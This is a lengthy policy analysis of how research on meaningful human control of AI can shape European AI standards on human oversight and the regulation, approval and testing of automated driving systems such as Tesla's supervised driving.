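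Two parts of the 2025 draft of EN 18286 are relevant to meaningful human control. The clauses on roles, responsibilities, authority and competence inside the provider's organisation come close to the tracing condition. An annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights could help a team find out whose reasons its system should track, but it is "informative", which means a firm can ignore it and still comply with the standard.

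### Ways in for a researcher

Joining a working group is the most influential route and the slowest. National bodies appoint the experts, so a researcher at Delft would apply to NEN, the Dutch body. Some national bodies charge for a seat on their committees. New members need time to learn the procedure and earn the trust of people who have been meeting for years.

A research project can also take part as a liaison organisation, contributing to the work without a vote. COBALT, an EU-funded research project on cybersecurity certification, obtained this status with JTC 21 in early 2026. A project on human control could also apply, but it would have to start early, because a four-year project that seeks liaison status in its third year may end before the group finishes its draft.

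Commenting during the public enquiry takes the least effort. ETUC explains that anyone in a country with a CEN or CENELEC member can comment through the national body, but the national deadline may fall before the European one. Commenters usually fill in a form giving the clause, the problem and a proposed change. The proposed change matters most because the editor needs wording to put into the text.

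Suppose a draft standard said, "The provider shall test the system for automation bias." A researcher could cite the experiment on Greek teachers, in which the AI label mattered only when the grade was too harsh, and propose adding "using errors that favour the person affected and errors that disadvantage them". An editor can accept this quickly. A comment that the draft neglects moral responsibility may be just as true, but it gives the editor no text to insert.

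Committee work is mostly unpaid, though the EU funds some of it through StandICT.eu, a programme for European experts working on digital standards. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Patrick Bezombes, Eva Marečková and Enrico Panai as fellows for the draft on human oversight. It lists Bezombes and Panai as convenors, the people who run a group's meetings. For a postdoc rewarded only for papers, such a grant may be the easiest way to justify time spent on committee work.

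A workshop agreement is quicker to produce than a standard because the registered participants agree on the text themselves, without a vote by countries. One such workshop, on healthcare buildings, started on 3 June 2026 and had a draft open for comment by 9 November, according to CEN-CENELEC. A research centre could use one to set out, for example, how to plant errors in an oversight test or how to report hits and false alarms. Following the agreement would not give a firm a presumption that it meets the law, but JTC 21 could borrow from the tested text when it next revises a standard.

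In 2023 the Commission adopted a code of practice on standardisation for universities and other research organisations. It encourages them to consider standards early in a project, to train researchers in standardisation and to recognise such work in their careers. This addresses one of the obstacles the Delft programmes faced. But the code is a recommendation, so universities can still promote people for their papers. A centre could apply the code without waiting for its university by budgeting for one person's committee work and counting an accepted comment as an output.

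### What the draft on human oversight covers

JTC 21 originally planned a single standard on trustworthy AI. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* lists seven topics for it, including human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. By late 2025 the committee was working on a first part about logging, transparency and human oversight, and a second about accuracy and robustness. In March 2026 the Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), registered a third part on transparency and human oversight. The public draft of this third part dropped transparency and covered only human oversight.

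BSI published the British version on 30 July 2026. The German enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the table of contents, and several of its headings match problems that researchers have studied.

| Heading in the draft | Related research problem | What the heading leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Drivers such as Banner have too little time to step in | How a provider finds out how much time people need |
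| Overload and conflict | Overseers have too many cases, or tasks that pull against each other | Whether there is any limit on workload, and what kind of conflict is meant |
| Testing for automation bias | Doctors repeat an AI's mistakes | Whether real overseers must take part, and what result is good enough |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | AI agents act faster than anyone can check | What a provider must do instead |

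The draft also sorts oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. This distinction is useful because each kind makes different demands on people. Someone who waits for alerts depends on the system to recognise its own failures, while someone who monitors continuously has to stay attentive for hours. Other headings, on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and on bringing the system to a safe state, closely follow the wording of Article 14.

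A contents page lists topics without giving the requirements, so "Testing for automation bias" could be the heading for a demanding experiment or for a one-sentence instruction that the provider consider the matter. The clauses on testing, awareness of automation bias and interpreting outputs all start on page 21, so the testing clause takes up less than a page, and probably much less. That is too short to specify samples, planted errors and pass marks, although the clause could refer to another document that does. The requirements for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, run from page 24 to page 26.

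None of the headings corresponds to a general tracking condition, though other standards may cover part of it. JTC 21 has separate drafts on risk management and on bias, and a team that identified the risks to everyone affected would find many of the reasons its system should respond to. But a list of risks would leave out some reasons. For instance, an applicant's wish to present herself in her own way might not count as a risk to anyone.

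The contents also concentrate on "designated persons", the people a firm appoints as overseers. Most of them work for the deployer, at the near end of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale. A designer or a manager could equally meet the tracing condition. No heading mentions a requirement for providers to name such a person, although "Review of oversight assignments" might cover this.

A reader looking for tracing could easily mistake "traceability" in the sister draft on logging for the same thing. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces the definition, which is about using a system's logs to reconstruct how it was working. Such logs would help establish that hiring software rejected an applicant on a certain day because of a certain score. They would not necessarily show who had set the pass mark, or whether that person knew what effect it would have. A researcher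 could propose a modest change to an existing requirement so that the log also records human decisions of this kind.

The drafters are hardly to blame for the omissions. The Commission asked for standards that support particular articles of the Act, and each standard ends with an annex that links its clauses to the law. Article 14 contains no tracking condition, so a clause imposing one would have had nothing to link to. The Act's requirement on understanding is also limited. Since July 2026, firms have had to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but the Act expressly does not require them to guarantee any individual's level of it. Researchers who want a full tracking or tracing condition in European law would have to persuade legislators first.

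Even so, the draft goes further than a checklist with a stop button. On the six levels of uptake, it puts some concerns of oversight research into a text, and may turn them into requirements if the wording is strong enough. That wouldn't prove the research caused the change, since human factors specialists have worried about reaction time and overload for decades. The drafts have some influence even before adoption, since the interim guideline from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, refers firms to the earlier combined version.

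The national bodies' comments would best show what they want to change, but CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participants. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for public comments, showed four comments in August 2026. This was early in the enquiry, and committee members may send their views by other routes, so the figure is a poor guide to the total. Still, a careful comment from a researcher would probably not have been overlooked among so few, at least in Britain. If the national bodies approve the draft, it could be published without another vote. If they reject it, as they did the first draft of EN 18286, researchers in the working group will have a second chance to improve it.

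### Guidance and requirements

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The draft on logging, for example, states that an AI system "shall be designed and implemented with the technical capability to automatically record events", so a provider whose system lacks that capability does not comply. When the drafters copied the Act's definition of an AI system, they changed "may" to "can" because "may" would have expressed permission rather than possibility.

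ISO/IEC 42105, the international counterpart to the European draft, is titled *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. National bodies voted on it until February 2026, and by June it was at the final stage before publication. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it with the same German committee that deals with the European draft, so an expert there can work on both. Because ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance, a firm can adopt the parts it likes, and an auditor could not fail the firm for leaving out the rest.

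This makes guidance weaker but easier to influence. A committee may accept "overseers should have time to examine the evidence" when it would argue for months over the same sentence with "shall", because every national body would have to consider which of its companies would fail. Guidance can also gain force later if a hospital writes it into a contract with a supplier or a court treats it as evidence of good practice. Researchers with a promising result that nobody has repeated should probably aim for guidance, because a premature requirement could oblige thousands of firms to adopt a measure that does not work. Cognitive forcing, for example, looked promising until Schlicker and colleagues tested it.

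A finished international standard does not automatically count towards compliance in Europe. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, and found it unsuitable for the quality management duties in the AI Act because its aim and its concept of risk differ from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write EN 18286. Similarly, following ISO/IEC 42105 does not guarantee that a firm meets Article 14 of the Act.

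ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, deals with the controllability of automated AI systems. TS stands for "technical specification", a form that ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when experts cannot yet agree on a full standard. It defines control in engineering terms, as a controller's ability to observe a system's state and change it. It also covers the handover of control from machine to person, which takes time and effort and can go wrong. Engineers could use this to analyse a car that asks its driver to take over. The specification does not cover tracking or tracing, so a product could be fully controllable in this sense without being under meaningful human control.

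The wider concept might fit better in some projects that are at an earlier stage. ETUC's newsletters mention international work on how organisations should introduce human-machine teams, a collection of examples of such teams, and a preliminary project on what human oversight means for governance and management. The preliminary project could cover responsibility beyond the designated overseer. A research group with good case studies could offer them to the collection now, with far less argument than changing a requirement would involve.

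### Who does the work, and who can read it

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, argues that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replies that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. Its figure comes from a spring 2025 survey that 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered.

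The survey does not settle the matter. If just over half of those 146 belonged to the groups the Commission names, and all 49 people who did not answer worked for companies, those groups' true share would be about 38 per cent. "Independents" may also include consultants with industrial clients, and the complaint asked for those clients to be made public. Most importantly, a headcount does not measure influence. An academic who attends one meeting in four counts as much in the survey as a company's full-time standards manager who has read every draft.

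Outsiders cannot check who employs the committee's experts. Its online platform shows only which national body appointed each one, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it doesn't hold this information either. It opposes applying the conflict-of-interest rules of its own expert groups, arguing that they would exclude the companies that sell AI systems and know most about them. The concern about exclusion is fair, but it doesn't justify keeping employers secret. The inquiry was still open in May 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

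Some public-interest groups have a strong position in writing AI standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups, and ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC about €366,000 for standards work in all fields, not only AI. These groups need evidence but seldom have laboratories to produce it. Researchers without time for committee meetings could supply them with results and proposed wording.

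Lack of time is probably a greater obstacle than hostility. In December 2025, the editor of the draft that still combined logging, transparency and human oversight sent out a revised text, and members had until 4 January to ask for changes, so volunteers had to work on it over Christmas. The draft on risk management attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration. Academics have to fit reading them around their teaching, whereas a company can pay someone to read them all.

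Yet the committee lacks technical experts, and Commission officials told its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen that this shortage was largely to blame for the delays. A researcher who knows how to measure an overseer's hit rate therefore has expertise the committee needs, provided she can explain it to lawyers and software engineers in the same meeting.

Drafts also cost money to buy. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight, which runs to about 29 pages, and at least €74.40 for the draft of ISO/IEC 42105. BSI's site lets people read and comment on the European draft online. A university can afford DIN's prices, but they may deter a small charity or an interested hospital manager. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards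 it has already cited in the Official Journal, so the right of access would begin only after comments can no longer change the text.

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure for AI standards. In October 2025 their technical board allowed publication without a formal vote whenever the enquiry has a positive result. It also asked JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, after which the working groups would make final comments. Some experts objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to take account of their concerns. The measures save months, but they favour experts who already take part. A researcher who joins late may not see a draft until its main choices are settled, and if the enquiry succeeds there is no second vote in which to seek support.

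Two weeks earlier, the board had postponed new projects that do not directly serve the Commission's request until the requested standards have completed their enquiries and the comments on them are resolved. A proposal for a dedicated European standard on meaningful human control would have had to wait, so a clause in an existing draft is a more realistic aim for now.

### Whether the delay helps

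The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) gives the late standards as one of the reasons. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, a delay of 16 months.
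- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, a delay of 12 months.

The Commission first proposed starting the duties only when standards and other support were available. The final law has fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standard on human oversight is late. Providers would then have to show compliance by other means. The Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps, and it may reconsider writing its own specifications if the standards prove inadequate.

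If the draft on human oversight takes as long as EN 18286 did, about a year from the start of the enquiry to citation, the Commission would cite it around August 2027. Providers of hiring software would then have four months to apply it. This is tight for a firm that has to redesign a screen and test it on real overseers, though it could start from the draft, at the risk that the wording changes.

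Despite the delay, researchers who want to influence this edition of prEN 18229-3 need results before its national enquiries close, long before December 2027. After that, the working group mainly deals with the comments it has received. A laboratory that began a large experiment in October 2026 would probably have its results too late for this edition. The delay most helps researchers who already have results, such as those from the 2026 studies of doctors and teachers, which appeared too late for the drafting but in time for the enquiry.

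New experiments could still inform later texts. CEN normally reviews its standards every five years and can revise them sooner. The Omnibus also obliges the Commission to request, without undue delay, standards that help firms comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. A standard on overseeing AI in medical devices could be more specific than one written for every sector, and could perhaps state a minimum hit rate. Researchers who want this should speak to the Commission and the medical device committees before the request goes out, because one sentence in it can decide what the committee has to cover.

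The postponement also harms the people affected by these systems. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. An employer could therefore install hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years outside the oversight rules, as long as nobody redesigns it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Each month of delay adds more exempt systems, and a better standard will not help the applicants they reject.

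The extra time will help only if people use it to test the draft. A provider and a research group could try the clause on automation bias with the people who actually oversee AI systems at a hospital or an employer, and report where two assessors reached different verdicts. This would give JTC 21 evidence about its own wording, which general experiments on AI advice cannot provide. The Omnibus doesn't fund such trials, and companies have little reason to volunteer for them while the duties are more than a year away.

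## Getting the research into vehicle approval and driver licensing

The standards committees are still working on human oversight, but vehicle rules already cover drivers' attention and handing control back to them. These rules use the terms of human factors rather than those of tracking and tracing.

### How a car with automation gets approved

Governments negotiate most of the technical requirements at UNECE as UN regulations, and national authorities apply them. A manufacturer takes its car or component to one authority, such as RDW in the Netherlands, which tests it before it goes on sale. An ordinary EU type approval is valid in every member state. RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year for complete vehicles and components such as driver assistance systems.

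Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation lets an authority provisionally approve a new technology that breaks existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The approval initially applies only in that authority's country and any others that choose to recognise it. A committee of national officials then votes on whether to extend it to the whole EU. This requires support from at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65 per cent of the population, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). If the vote passes, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) says this takes around two years, after which every manufacturer can use the technology.

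Engineers sort automation into six levels, which determine what the person in the driver's seat has to do.

| Level | What the car does | What the person has to do | Who usually answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Warns, or helps with steering or speed but not both | Drive | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road constantly and correct the car | The driver |
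| 3 | Drives itself in stated conditions | Take over when the car asks | The manufacturer while the system drives, the driver after taking over |
| 4 | Drives itself in stated conditions and stops safely without help | Nothing while the system drives | The manufacturer or operator |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing | The manufacturer or operator |

The last column is only a rough guide. Type approval determines whether a car may be sold, but who pays or goes to court after a crash depends on national law.

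### What eleven experts agreed on

The Delft centre's most direct attempt to learn what approval authorities and manufacturers need was a workshop for 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government agencies. Calvert and Zgonnikov published the results in February 2025. (Their acknowledgements date the workshop to June 2025, evidently by mistake.) The participants heard a presentation on meaningful human control, then discussed in small groups where it was missing. They agreed on eight issues:

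- Drivers at levels 2 and 3 often misunderstand their role, trust the car too much, or don't know which mode it is in.
- Automated cars will cause new kinds of crash, for example when their caution surprises the driver behind.
- Manufacturers overstate what their systems can do, and drivers, regulators and manufacturers mistrust one another.
- Driving tests examine people on conventional cars, and drivers who rarely steer lose skill.
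- Cars have too few fallbacks for when a driver fails to step in.
- Nobody has clearly divided responsibility between driver and system, and naming a liable party doesn't settle who is ethically accountable.
- Regulators interpret vague rules differently and have no guidance on how to assess meaningful human control.
- Competition, especially in China and the United States, pushes companies to release systems faster than regulators can respond.

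A group of this size is good at finding common concerns. If one specialist in five would raise a certain problem, the chance that at least one of 11 randomly chosen specialists raises it is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91 per cent. If only one in twenty would raise it, the chance falls to 43 per cent. Both figures are too high for this workshop, because the organisers chose whom to invite. The workshop therefore probably missed some rarer concerns. It also can't show how many people share the concerns it found, or which matter most, since the participants did not rank them.

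The participants' agreement that meaningful human control has an essential role is even weaker evidence, because their hosts work on the concept and had just presented it to them. Calvert and Zgonnikov concede that people can recognize the eight problems without the concept. They add that no other approach covers as much, but they do not compare the concept with any other approach.

They also wrongly write that the driver must remain vigilant at all times at level 3, which is the requirement at level 2. At level 3 the driver may look away but must be able to resume driving when the car signals. Measuring whether people can do that in time requires a different test from measuring whether they can watch a road for hours.

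The group proposed setting up learning communities around particular uses, such as trucking or public transport. It also proposed assessing drivers continually, perhaps through short modules or simulator sessions that change with the software, and having authorities certify a car's safety repeatedly, including after updates. Calvert and Zgonnikov conclude that assessing drivers and vehicles separately is no longer feasible. In the Netherlands, RDW approves the car and CBR examines the driver, so a car and a driver can each pass without anyone having tested how they perform together.

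### One car in three layers

A white paper by researchers at TU Delft and SINTEF offers a framework for examining people, vehicles and infrastructure together. Each has its own layer, with one side for reasons and another for whoever or whatever exercises control.

In the people layer, the reasons are values, plans and intentions, and the controllers are drivers, designers and police officers. In the vehicle layer, the reasons take the form of legislation, the operational design domain and the limits that programmers set, and the controller is the driving software. In the infrastructure layer, the reasons appear in road design, signs and markings, and the controllers are traffic signals and traffic management centres. For example, if double-parked cars block an automated car that will not cross a solid white line by itself, a traffic centre could permit it to cross once.

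The white paper recommends that governments bring manufacturers, drivers' organisations and others together for an exercise in which they list the reasons and controllers in each layer, for today and for some years ahead. Next they draw tracking lines from people's reasons to the vehicle and the road, and tracing lines from the machines to the people who oversee them. Gaps appear where a reason has not reached a law or a control system. They then work through what-if cases, asking who would be responsible and how to reduce the risk. A law could later require carmakers and road authorities to include such work in an action plan.

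The white paper does not carry out the exercise for a real car. A suitable candidate is the Tesla system that RDW approved in April 2026. Tesla then called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. It steers, controls speed, and handles junctions and roundabouts, but it is a level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it throughout. In the Netherlands drivers may take their hands off the wheel. A first attempt at the lists might look like this:

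| Layer | Reasons | Controllers |
|---|---|---|
| People | The driver wants to arrive safely and on time, people on foot and on bicycles want cars to keep to the limit and leave them room, and legislators want both | Driver, Tesla's designers, approval authorities, police |
| Vehicle | The speed setting, the rules for overtaking, the warnings to an inattentive driver | Driving software, cabin camera, steering wheel and pedals |
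| Infrastructure | Speed limits, cycle streets, lane markings | Road authorities |

For a car to track the legislator's reasons on speed, the limit must pass from the legislator to a sign, from the sign to the car's cameras, and from the cameras to the car's speed. This chain breaks in at least two places. In July 2026 the Belgian organisation Johanna.be tested Tesla's system in 30 km/h zones in Brussels. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, with an average speed of 44 km/h, and often displayed the wrong limit, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). It also tried to overtake cyclists in cycle streets. A road safety group's test in one city is a small sample, but it shows that a car can fail to respond to a limit that is in force on the road.

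The other break was deliberate. Until November 2026, a driver could set the car to exceed the limit it detected by up to 50 per cent. With the delay and braking from the dusk example, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 19 metres from 45 km/h. The setting let drivers put their hurry ahead of the reason for the limit. According to Traficom, the justification was that the car sometimes misreads a limit and would otherwise go too slowly, and that keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when others speed. Misreading is a real problem, but it would only justify letting drivers correct the detected limit when it is wrong.

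Tracing leads mainly to the driver. A senior specialist at Traficom called active monitoring and intervention by the driver "the system's primary means of risk management". Yet Tesla's manual warns that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres or mistakes. To intervene, a driver whose hands are in her lap must first find the wheel, which may be turning, while watching the traffic. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip.

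In a hypothetical case, a car travelling at 80 km/h on an icy road starts to drift sideways at one metre per second, one metre from the oncoming lane. It will cross the line in one second. The driver might take 1.5 seconds to react if her hands are on the wheel, and two seconds if she has to move them there first. She can prevent the crossing only by anticipating it, which requires knowing where the software tends to fail. Traficom also expects drivers to anticipate errors, because the system can react faster than they can.

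Germany's transport minister made his support conditional on drivers remaining "100% responsible for safe vehicle operation", according to Daily Sabah's *Tesla renames FSD to 'Assisted Driving' in Europe after criticism*. That requirement establishes that responsibility is meant to be traced to the driver, but it doesn't give the driver in the icy case any more time. Someone at Tesla who knows how the software fails, or an official who accepted the risk, is better placed to meet the tracing condition, and in the exercise, they would be asked to accept that responsibility by name.

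There is a further gap when drivers cross a border. Italy recognised the Dutch approval in November but still requires hands on the wheel. A Dutch driver on holiday there may be breaking the law by using the car as she does at home. Unless the car changes its behaviour at the border, the legislator's reason for the rule can affect whether she holds the wheel only if she knows Italian law.

### What the UN regulations demand

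UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), on automated lane keeping, was the first UN rule for Level 3 driving. Under it, the activated system is "in primary control of the vehicle". The car has to check that the driver is available and ask them to take over (a "transition demand") when it can't continue. It must then immediately suspend any on-board display that the driver was using for something else, as UNECE explains in an amendment. If the driver does not respond, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, whereas Banner had about four seconds and no warning. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation has allowed since 2023, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

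Regulation 157 thus gives the driver time and provides a fallback, both of which the Delft workshop asked for. The Delft driving project may have had some influence, since the dates fit its claim to have reached UNECE's work. A simpler explanation is that officials based these clauses on human factors research, without any theory of responsibility. Researchers in that field, such as Louw and colleagues in 2015, were already studying how inattentive drivers resume control.

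For level 2, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver control assistance, keeps the driver fully responsible for monitoring the road and the system, so the driver is not guaranteed any time to take over. Instead, the car must monitor the driver's engagement. The regulation already permits hands-free driving on motorways. It forbids a setting that makes the car exceed the speed limit it has detected, and it requires manufacturers to inform drivers so that they do not overestimate the system.

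GlobalAutoRegs' archive of negotiating papers, *UN Regulation No. 171*, gives a better idea of who shaped this rule. In July 2021 OICA, which represents carmakers, and CLEPA, which represents their suppliers, submitted joint papers on driver monitoring, driver engagement and the naming of systems. The FIA Foundation submitted a paper on hands-off driving. Two years later OICA and CLEPA commented on the monitoring clauses, while Germany and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, proposed clauses on speed limits. CLEPA says it "proudly contributed" to the regulation.

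Academic findings may have entered through any of these papers, or through a ministry's advisers. Even so, the record suggests that a researcher with a proposal on driver monitoring should look for a government or organisation that already submits papers, and give it a draft clause with the evidence attached.

In June 2026 UNECE's forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life, and show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and record safety data. Manufacturers must also keep reporting on its performance in use.

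Several of these requirements resemble the workshop's proposals. Continued monitoring is close to repeated certification, and the comparison with a human driver is the one needed in the dusk example. But Calvert and Zgonnikov noted that authorities in many countries were already developing certification protocols when the experts met, so the resemblance most likely arose because both groups were responding to the same problem.

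The new rules cover more of tracking than of tracing. A car that must obey traffic law and match a competent driver responds to many of society's reasons, provided that "competent" includes courtesy towards a hesitant cyclist. An audited management system should make it clear which company answers for a failure, but a company can pass an audit even if no single employee understands both the software and its effects. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that UNECE's experts are also preparing guidance on interpreting the rules, including those on interaction between the system and its users. Researchers could propose examples for that guidance more easily than amendments to the rules. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

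### The Dutch approval of supervised self-driving

RDW tested Tesla's system for more than 18 months before granting the provisional approval on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 3,000 hours of testing and over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not.

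The approval relies on driver monitoring. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and her hands are free to take the wheel. If she remains inattentive, the car warns her and eventually disables the system for a while. In April RDW argued that this strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it had changed its wording to "at least as safe as", the minimum Article 39 requires.

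The evidence on ordinary drivers is thinner than these figures suggest. Before the approval, the drivers were people in Tesla's test programme. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla's published comparison was between its own professional engineers and ordinary owners. The distances driven with the system were also so much shorter that seven traffic-safety researchers considered a comparison of crash rates impossible. Tesla therefore used substitutes such as hard braking and horn use. Tests with professionals who expect the car to fail are a poor guide to how owners will behave on a commute they have driven many times.

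Experience since the approval is more relevant but still limited. In June RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It did not define "relevant" or say whether the system was switched on for the whole distance. If ordinary driving causes about five deaths per billion kilometres, the expected number over 24 million is 0.12, so even a system twice as dangerous would probably have caused none. If "relevant" covers all serious crashes, a record of none is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 8 million kilometres. RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, so the evidence should improve.

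As a partner in the driving project, RDW knew of the Delft research, but neither of its explanations of the approval mentions meaningful human control. They say the driver must always remain in control, by which RDW means watching the road and being ready to steer. The Delft researchers would call this only operational control.

Pressure from other countries changed the car after its approval. Sweden objected to the speed margin, and France raised concerns about speeding and attention. Germany negotiated a compromise with Tesla, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. On 3 November the maximum margin fell from 50 to 10 per cent and the system got its new name. Two weeks later RDW approved earlier attention warnings and a requirement to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that looking away during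 a manoeuvre now counts as a full violation.

These changes reach the fifth level of uptake, a changed design, but officials worried about speeding and distraction brought them about. The speed margin is a good example of a tracking failure, though people noticed the problem without needing that concept.

ETSC doesn't think the changes go far enough. In April, in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it objected to "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" deciding on the basis of one national approval. In its *Q&A* (2026), published two weeks before a possible vote on 15 December, ETSC argues that Regulation 171 forbids any preset margin, whether 50 per cent or 10, and that hands-free driving should remain limited to cars that really drive themselves. SicurAUTO.it reports that ETSC knows of no case in which the committee has rejected an Article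 39 proposal. If the committee rejected this one, RDW would have to withdraw its approval within six months. Eleven other countries have recognised the approval, including Finland, where Traficom was still examining it in June.

### Ratings for driver engagement

Euro NCAP can't keep a car off the market, but it publishes safety ratings that buyers see. In 2020 it graded ten assisted-driving systems on how well they drove, kept the driver engaged, and responded in an emergency. The engagement grade covered marketing, driver monitoring, how easily the driver could steer along with the system, and how clearly the car showed its status. Tesla's Autopilot scored highest on everything except engagement, where it came last, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot gets top marks for performance but trashed for driver engagement* (2020).

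Euro NCAP objected to the name, which suggested full automation, and to promotional material that contradicted the handbook. The car monitored the driver through the steering wheel, as Banner's car had, and did not use its cabin camera for this. When the driver steered, the car resisted and then switched the system off, which discouraged shared control. Each criticism fits one of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed a year later. For instance, the name gives the driver a false picture of the system, and the resistance at the wheel reduces her ability to act. The ratings came before that paper, so they can't have drawn on it, but they show that consumer testers can turn similar concerns into a score without philosophical terms.

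At level 2, good driving can't make up for poor monitoring, because a car that drives better gives its driver fewer reasons to pay attention while leaving her responsible for the remaining errors. Electrek thought the rating should perhaps give more weight to how well the car drove, which makes sense for a car that needs no supervision.

Tesla has since made most of the changes that would have improved the rating. The approved European version monitors the driver's eyes, and its name no longer suggests that the car drives itself. But Tesla also had other reasons to make these changes. The NTSB had criticised Autopilot's driver monitoring, Regulation 171 came into force in 2024, and Tesla needed RDW's approval, so nobody can say how much the rating contributed.

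### Licensing people to supervise a car

Drivers need no special training or licence to use Tesla's system. Before they first switch it on in Europe, they complete a tutorial with a two-question quiz, described in Jalopnik's *European Tesla Owners Now Have Full Self-Driving*. They pick which picture shows the system in operation and answer whether the driver is responsible for safety while it is on.

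The second question nearly meets half of the tracing condition, because it makes the driver acknowledge that she is answerable. The quiz doesn't cover the other half, which is knowing what the car can and can't do. A driver could answer both questions correctly and still not know that the car may misread a speed limit or perform badly on sharp bends. Two more questions on known failures would cost Tesla almost nothing, and an authority could require them under the existing duty to inform drivers. A quiz doesn't show that a driver can act on what she knows, but she might at least learn from it where she needs to keep her hands on the wheel.

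The workshop's proposal for continuing assessment would require much more. If each of the 40,000 Dutch drivers took a one-hour simulator session a year, and an examiner could supervise 1,600 sessions a year, CBR would need 25 more examiners, as well as the simulators. That is affordable for one brand's early customers but less so once most new cars have such systems. Someone would also have to show that a yearly hour helps, since a driver may perform well in the simulator and stop paying attention a month later. The participants raised a similar worry that people might drive differently after the exam than during it.

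A cheaper option is to assess drivers in the car. The cabin camera already registers when the driver looks away, and the system already disables itself for a while after repeated violations. An authority could require the driver to complete a short refresher before switching it on again, and to answer new questions after any update that changes how the car behaves. This would link the driver's assessment to the software, as the workshop participants wanted. The manufacturer would then be examining its own customers, so the authority would have to set the questions and see the results.

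### Why manufacturers and authorities resist

Carmakers have a reasonable case against some further demands. If a system prevents crashes, each extra month of testing means more deaths, and Elon Musk has made this argument about France. Traficom accepts that the system may reduce accidents caused by human error and that it often makes safer decisions than a person. Too many warnings may also lead drivers to switch off a useful system. But the argument about lives saved assumes that the system prevents crashes, which is what the tests are meant to establish, and the distances driven so far are too short to show it.

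Commercial interests are harder to separate from safety arguments. In emails that Reuters obtained, a Tesla representative called the process "mission critical" for the company's management, and Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice for five months of RDW's work. RDW then proposed a less detailed review, according to The News International. RDW says it judges all manufacturers objectively and independently. Still, an authority that has to argue with an applicant over fees has a reason not to add tests that no regulation requires, such as an experiment with ordinary drivers.

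Manufacturers also resist sharing information. One proposal for Regulation 157 would require an authority to notify its counterparts in other affected countries at least 30 days before it approves a system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA and CLEPA oppose mandatory advance notice but would share safety documents and lists of the countries where a system complies. RDW withholds some of what it learned about Tesla because the company supplied it in confidence. Companies need to protect their software, but results on how quickly drivers took back control would reveal little about the code. Publishing those results would let researchers check whether drivers can do what the approval assumes.

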